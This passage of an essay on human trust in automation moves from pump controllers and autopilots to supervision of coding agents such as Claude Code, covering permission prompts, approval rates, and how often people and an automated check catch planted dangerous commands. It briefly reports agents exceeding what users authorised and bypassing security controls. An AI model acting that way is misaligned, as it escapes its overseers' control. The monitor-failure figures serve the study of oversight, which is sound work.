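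False alarms can take up more time than the planted failures. Suppose that knowing about the test leads the operator to report five in 100 good batches as spoiled, up from two. Over 1,000 batches, that adds about 30 extra checks, or half an hour at a minute each. The supervisor has to count false alarms anyway, because someone who flagged nine batches in ten at random would also pass the test with probability 0.93.

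Planting failures lets the supervisor estimate the operator's detection rate, which ordinary experience cannot reveal. In the earlier example, the controller seems to get 90 batches in 100 right because the operator notices only ten of the 50 it spoils. If she also notices only two of ten planted failures, the supervisor can infer that she sees about a fifth of them, and so that the controller spoiled about 50 batches. He concludes that it should not be running. With so few planted failures, the estimate is rough. If she had happened to notice three, he would have estimated 33 spoiled batches and left the controller on. The estimate also depends on the planted failures being as easy to notice as the real ones.

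### Showing her where to look

The remedies so far are meant to make the operator look more, but a designer can also make the failure easier to notice. In Van Den Eijkel and colleagues' simulator, the control column moved whenever the autopilot moved the plane's controls, so a pilot could see or feel the autopilot working harder as ice built up. With the autopilot on, 12 of the 20 pilots noticed the ice from the column's movement. The other eight noticed only when the plane began to stall, and six of them did not have their hands on the column. Pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds earlier than those without.

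The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those holding the column may have been more alert to begin with. The column also moved during the engine failure, but none of the 13 pilots holding it named its movement as what first alerted them. Even so, a moving column seems to be a useful cue for a fault that has no instrument reading of its own, but in some newer aircraft the controls stay still when the autopilot acts.

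A robot can also display its confidence in each action, as in the 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues. This raises the detection rate by directing the operator's checks to the doubtful actions. Suppose the controller gets 90 batches in 100 right and marks 20 as doubtful, including eight of the ten spoiled ones. If the operator checks those 20, she catches eight failures, whereas 20 random checks would catch two on average.

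The operator can no longer judge the controller's success rate from her checks, because she inspects only the batches the display marks. Only 12 in 20 of those were good, or 60 per cent. If she relies on that figure, she will take over, since she gets 75 per cent right by hand. She will then have abandoned a good controller even though the display was working well. If she assumes that every unmarked batch is good, she will estimate 92 per cent, which is nearly right, but only because the display works. If the controller starts to fail without becoming unsure, the spoiled batches will be among those she never opens. Randomly checking a few unmarked batches each shift would guard against both mistakes.

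Software could also prompt her when she seems to be relying on the robot too much, such as when she accepts a diagnosis without opening the readings behind it. The life-support experiments indicate how often such a prompt could appear before an error. In Bahner and colleagues' study, 80 per cent of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully. The same was true of six of 11 in Reichenbach and colleagues' study, and of only seven of 18 in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. The other 11 in that experiment had opened everything they needed and still accepted the diagnosis, so the prompt would not have appeared for them.

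Time spent on each reading may be a better trigger than clicks. In that first experiment, people who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on readings that did not fit it, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Software cannot rely on short glances alone, because they are also normal when the diagnosis is right. But it could occasionally ask the operator to enter the value she has just read, or to state which reading rules out the next most likely fault. These requests would be harder to answer without thinking, though none of these experiments tested them.

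### Going too far

Better detection alone does not threaten trust in a good robot. If the operator goes from noticing 20 per cent of failures to 90 per cent, the apparent success rate of a robot that succeeds half the time falls from 0.90 to 0.55, while that of a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time falls only from 0.98 to 0.91. The danger comes from failures that she would not otherwise have encountered.

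Trust does react to failures. In an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis and was still low after five correct ones. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group without an early failure. The participants with lower trust responded sensibly, checking slightly more with no significant difference in how long they took. But they could not switch the aid off, so the experiment could not show whether any of them would have chosen disuse.

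The fixed-weights rule from the example of bad luck suggests when an operator with that choice would switch to manual. She starts with trust of 0.9, loses 30 per cent of it with each failure, and switches below 0.6. One failure takes her to 0.63, and a second immediately afterwards takes her to 0.44. If three successes come between the failures, the second leaves her at 0.61 and she keeps the robot on. A trainer who wants to show two failures should therefore space them out. He can also choose when to end the session. Five successes after two consecutive failures would bring her trust back to 0.91, but if he stops right after the second failure and she has a free choice the next morning, she starts the day in manual mode.

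Planted failures carry the same risk if the operator mistakes them for real ones. Suppose the controller spoils two batches in 100 and a supervisor plants five more failures. The operator would see the controller get 93 right. Someone who gets 75 right by hand would still rely on it, but an expert who gets 95 right would take over, even though the controller actually gets 98 right. Telling the operator about each planted failure as soon as she has responded, as airports do, lets her leave it out of the controller's record and count it only in her own.

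## Does the same loop appear when people delegate to AI agents?

An AI agent is a model with tools for actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and much of the evidence on how people supervise them comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Like the pump controller, Claude Code can do a task alone while a person decides how much to leave to it.

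### Permission settings as a loop

At its most cautious setting, Claude Code asks the user to approve each command or file change. She can approve a single command, tell the agent not to ask about that kind again, write rules that approve classes of commands in advance, or switch the prompts off. As she comes to trust the agent, she is likely to approve more in advance. She then sees fewer of its actions before they happen, and her later opinion of the agent depends on what she still sees.

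The dairy operator learned nothing about the controller while she ran the pump by hand, but a programmer who approves every command sees everything the agent proposes. The most cautious setting therefore gives her the most evidence about the agent, and low trust should be easier to correct as long as she keeps using it. She still doesn't learn how it would do if she left it alone for an hour, because she corrects its mistakes as they come up. The disuse trap better describes a programmer who goes back to writing all her code herself, or who never hands over a particular kind of task.

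### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans. People seem to consider plans carefully and let commands through. This fits the finding in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) that, in about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The two rejection rates measure different things, though, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something different.

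Attentive users could still approve 97 per cent of commands, because a perfect reviewer would approve that many if 97 in 100 were fine. The share of bad commands that users notice is a better measure of attention. To estimate it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

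If an agent proposed 20 dangerous commands, a user with the testers' average detection rate would stop about three of them, and one with the late-session rate would stop one. But the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not which behaviour the study measured, and this could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

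Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that would replace most of these prompts, and a low score for people supported its argument. The result is still plausible because it resembles the complacency experiments, in which people with other work to do missed the failures of automation whose reliability was steady.

Many users have chosen to stop reading most prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Users may be responding to their own good experiences or copying colleagues, as in the simulation of peer-driven overreliance, but these figures do not distinguish between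 the two.

A user who approves a dangerous command will probably notice if it deletes her files, but she may not notice if it sends a password to the wrong place. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, identified 23 kinds of failure from users' posts on Reddit and asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. The kinds that participants rated as more severe, such as an agent bypassing a security control, tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61).

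These ratings measure only what people expect to notice. If those expectations are right, most of the failures a user notices will be minor, and she will underestimate how much harm the agent can do. Participants were also less likely to report having experienced the kinds of failure rated harder to notice. Those failures may be rarer, or people may have experienced them without noticing.

### Do users hold back too much?

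Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The main evidence is the length of Claude Code's turns, or how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that capability alone doesn't explain this rise, because turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

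Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, succeeding half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure is not comparable with a 45-minute turn, which measures how long the model runs. An agent could finish a task that would take a person five hours within 45 minutes.

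The smooth rise in turn length is also weak evidence of an overhang. Users may have become more trusting, but they may also have set more ambitious tasks, and Anthropic was improving the product throughout. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while many new users were joining. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI make similar claims about unused capability, but both companies, like Anthropic, benefit if people hand over more work.

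Even if the overhang is real, it need not be a disuse trap. Users who give an agent more autonomy month by month are acting on evidence, so their trust may just be lagging behind a model that keeps improving. Some may also have good reasons to hold back. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that would take a programmer five hours. If she hands over such a task, checks the result and redoes the work when it is wrong, she saves 2.5 hours on average, minus the time spent checking. If checking takes three hours, she should do the work herself, even if she knows the agent's success rate exactly. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who similarly complained that supervising the agent made the work take several times longer than doing it alone.

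People may also withhold autonomy because they want the final say. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. On scales from 1 to 5, students' average trust was 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task and at most 2.85 for the others. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged having told it to send it.

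Doubts about quality may explain part of the difference, since the email task also had the lowest success rating (3.70). But most students thought the email was adequate or good. Students showed no similar demand for approval in the task of checking a final assignment before submission, although the researchers had designed it to have the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before acting. The researchers suggest that people want control over actions they cannot undo and others will see. Telling these students the agent's true success rate might not change their choice, in which case they would not be in a disuse trap by the test for lock-in.

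Usage data leave out people who have stopped using agents, and they are the people most likely to be in the trap. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, when a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned it with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else. Each prompt from a novice also led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert, so novices see less of what it can do. Someone who gives up after such a session may blame the agent for a problem that clearer instructions would have solved. However, Anthropic does not report whether these people came back.

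In the study by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it but thought it plausible. They were also more willing to delegate in future, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. All the participants had delegated to agents before, and most did so often, so the sample probably left out people who had given up after a bad failure. The result shows that many users can keep delegating after a failure, but not how many stop.

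### Does an old verdict outlast the model?

A programmer who stops using an agent because it performs worse than she does, and never tries its much better successor, is in the same position as the dairy operator after the engineer's overnight repair.

She has some advantages over the operator. She will probably hear about the release, and she can test the new model with little effort by giving it a small coding task and discarding the result if it is bad. But the product may keep the same name and look the same on screen, so she may apply her old opinion to the new model without thinking.

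No study appears to have followed people who rejected an older model to see whether they reconsidered after it improved. The nearest evidence concerns a change of task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, and the later reanalysis of belief updating used its data. The researchers told participants they were dealing with one AI, but set its accuracy at 30, 60 and 90 per cent for the three tasks. A person whose opinion of the AI was ten points higher than another's at the end of one task started the next with an opinion about three points higher.

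People thus carried over part of an opinion to a task where it might not apply. They might carry over more when only the model changes, or less if the company announces a major improvement. A programmer who has stopped using an agent also doesn't get the feedback that these participants always got.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and others on the reverse problem, showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and others that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. Neither finding shows whether someone who has stopped using a system will return to it. A company could test this by inviting a random half of its lapsed users to try one task with a new model, then comparing how many in each half were using it a few months later.

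### Users who trust an agent and still check it

Greater trust does not always mean less supervision. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

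That is probably part of the explanation, but interruptions would rise for other reasons too. A user who isn't asked to approve each command has to interrupt the agent to stop it, instead of refusing a command. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more guidance. People who dislike the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so some of the change may come from who keeps using it.

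We also can't tell from interruptions what share of failures users notice. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). A user could reliably stop an agent that was taking too long and still miss a dangerous command in the middle of its work. The rise in interruptions is therefore compatible with the testers' poor detection rate.

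*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) gives more direct evidence that trust and delegation can diverge. In the study, 56 engineering and computing students judged what were presented as an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do on a similar task in future.

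| Choice for a similar task | Trust of 0 to 2 | Trust of 3 | Trust of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the AI's help | 88 | 26 | 0 |
| Use it but check the output | 84 | 109 | 37 |
| Delegate fully | 3 | 18 | 27 |

Students kept control by checking or refusing in 172 of the 217 trials (79.3 per cent) where their trust was high, meaning a level of 3 or 4. Trust still made a large difference. Students chose full delegation in 12 per cent of trials at a trust level of 3 and in 42 per cent at a level of 4.

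These choices were about an imaginary future task, so participants could say they would check without the effort of reading their fiftieth permission prompt of the day. The choices also had no effect on the next trial, so the study could not create a loop. One result suggests how a loop might begin. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by a factor of about 1.22 with each task, or about 3.3 from the first task to the seventh, although trust showed no matching rise over the session. Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was learning, fatigue or growing comfort with the AI. If people hand over more as they get tired or used to a system, autonomy can grow even when they have no new reason to trust it.

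### When an automated check replaces the person

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, though users who had already chosen another default could keep it. In auto mode, software reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The agent then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

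The check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, so a command was nearly eight times as likely to get past a tester as past the check. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

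Keeping the person as a second safeguard would have helped little in the tester study. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Users who review every action carefully may be worse off if they let auto mode's check replace their own review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The post concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The pasteuriser operators monitored automation more when they trusted it less. If programmers do the same, those who trust the agent least review it most, so they have the most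 to lose by relying on the check instead.

Auto mode acts like a forced trial for someone who kept approving commands only because that was the default, and it may show her that the agent can work alone. But she also sees even less of what the agent does, so her decision to leave it running now depends partly on her trust in the check. She has little evidence about the check either, because she can see when it blocks a command but not when it lets a dangerous one through. If the check stops 89 per cent of dangerous commands and she later discovers one in ten of those it misses, it will seem to her to stop about 99 per cent.

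A fall in the number of blocked commands is also ambiguous, because the agent may have become safer or the check may have become worse at spotting danger. To find out which, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many the check stops. Users are unlikely to do this, so they have to rely on figures from the company or outside testers.

When repeated blocks bring the prompts back, the user has to make decisions after the check has flagged several actions as risky. She may read these prompts more carefully because they are rare, which would fit the testers' better performance early in a session. But she may also understand them less well because she hasn't been following the agent's work.
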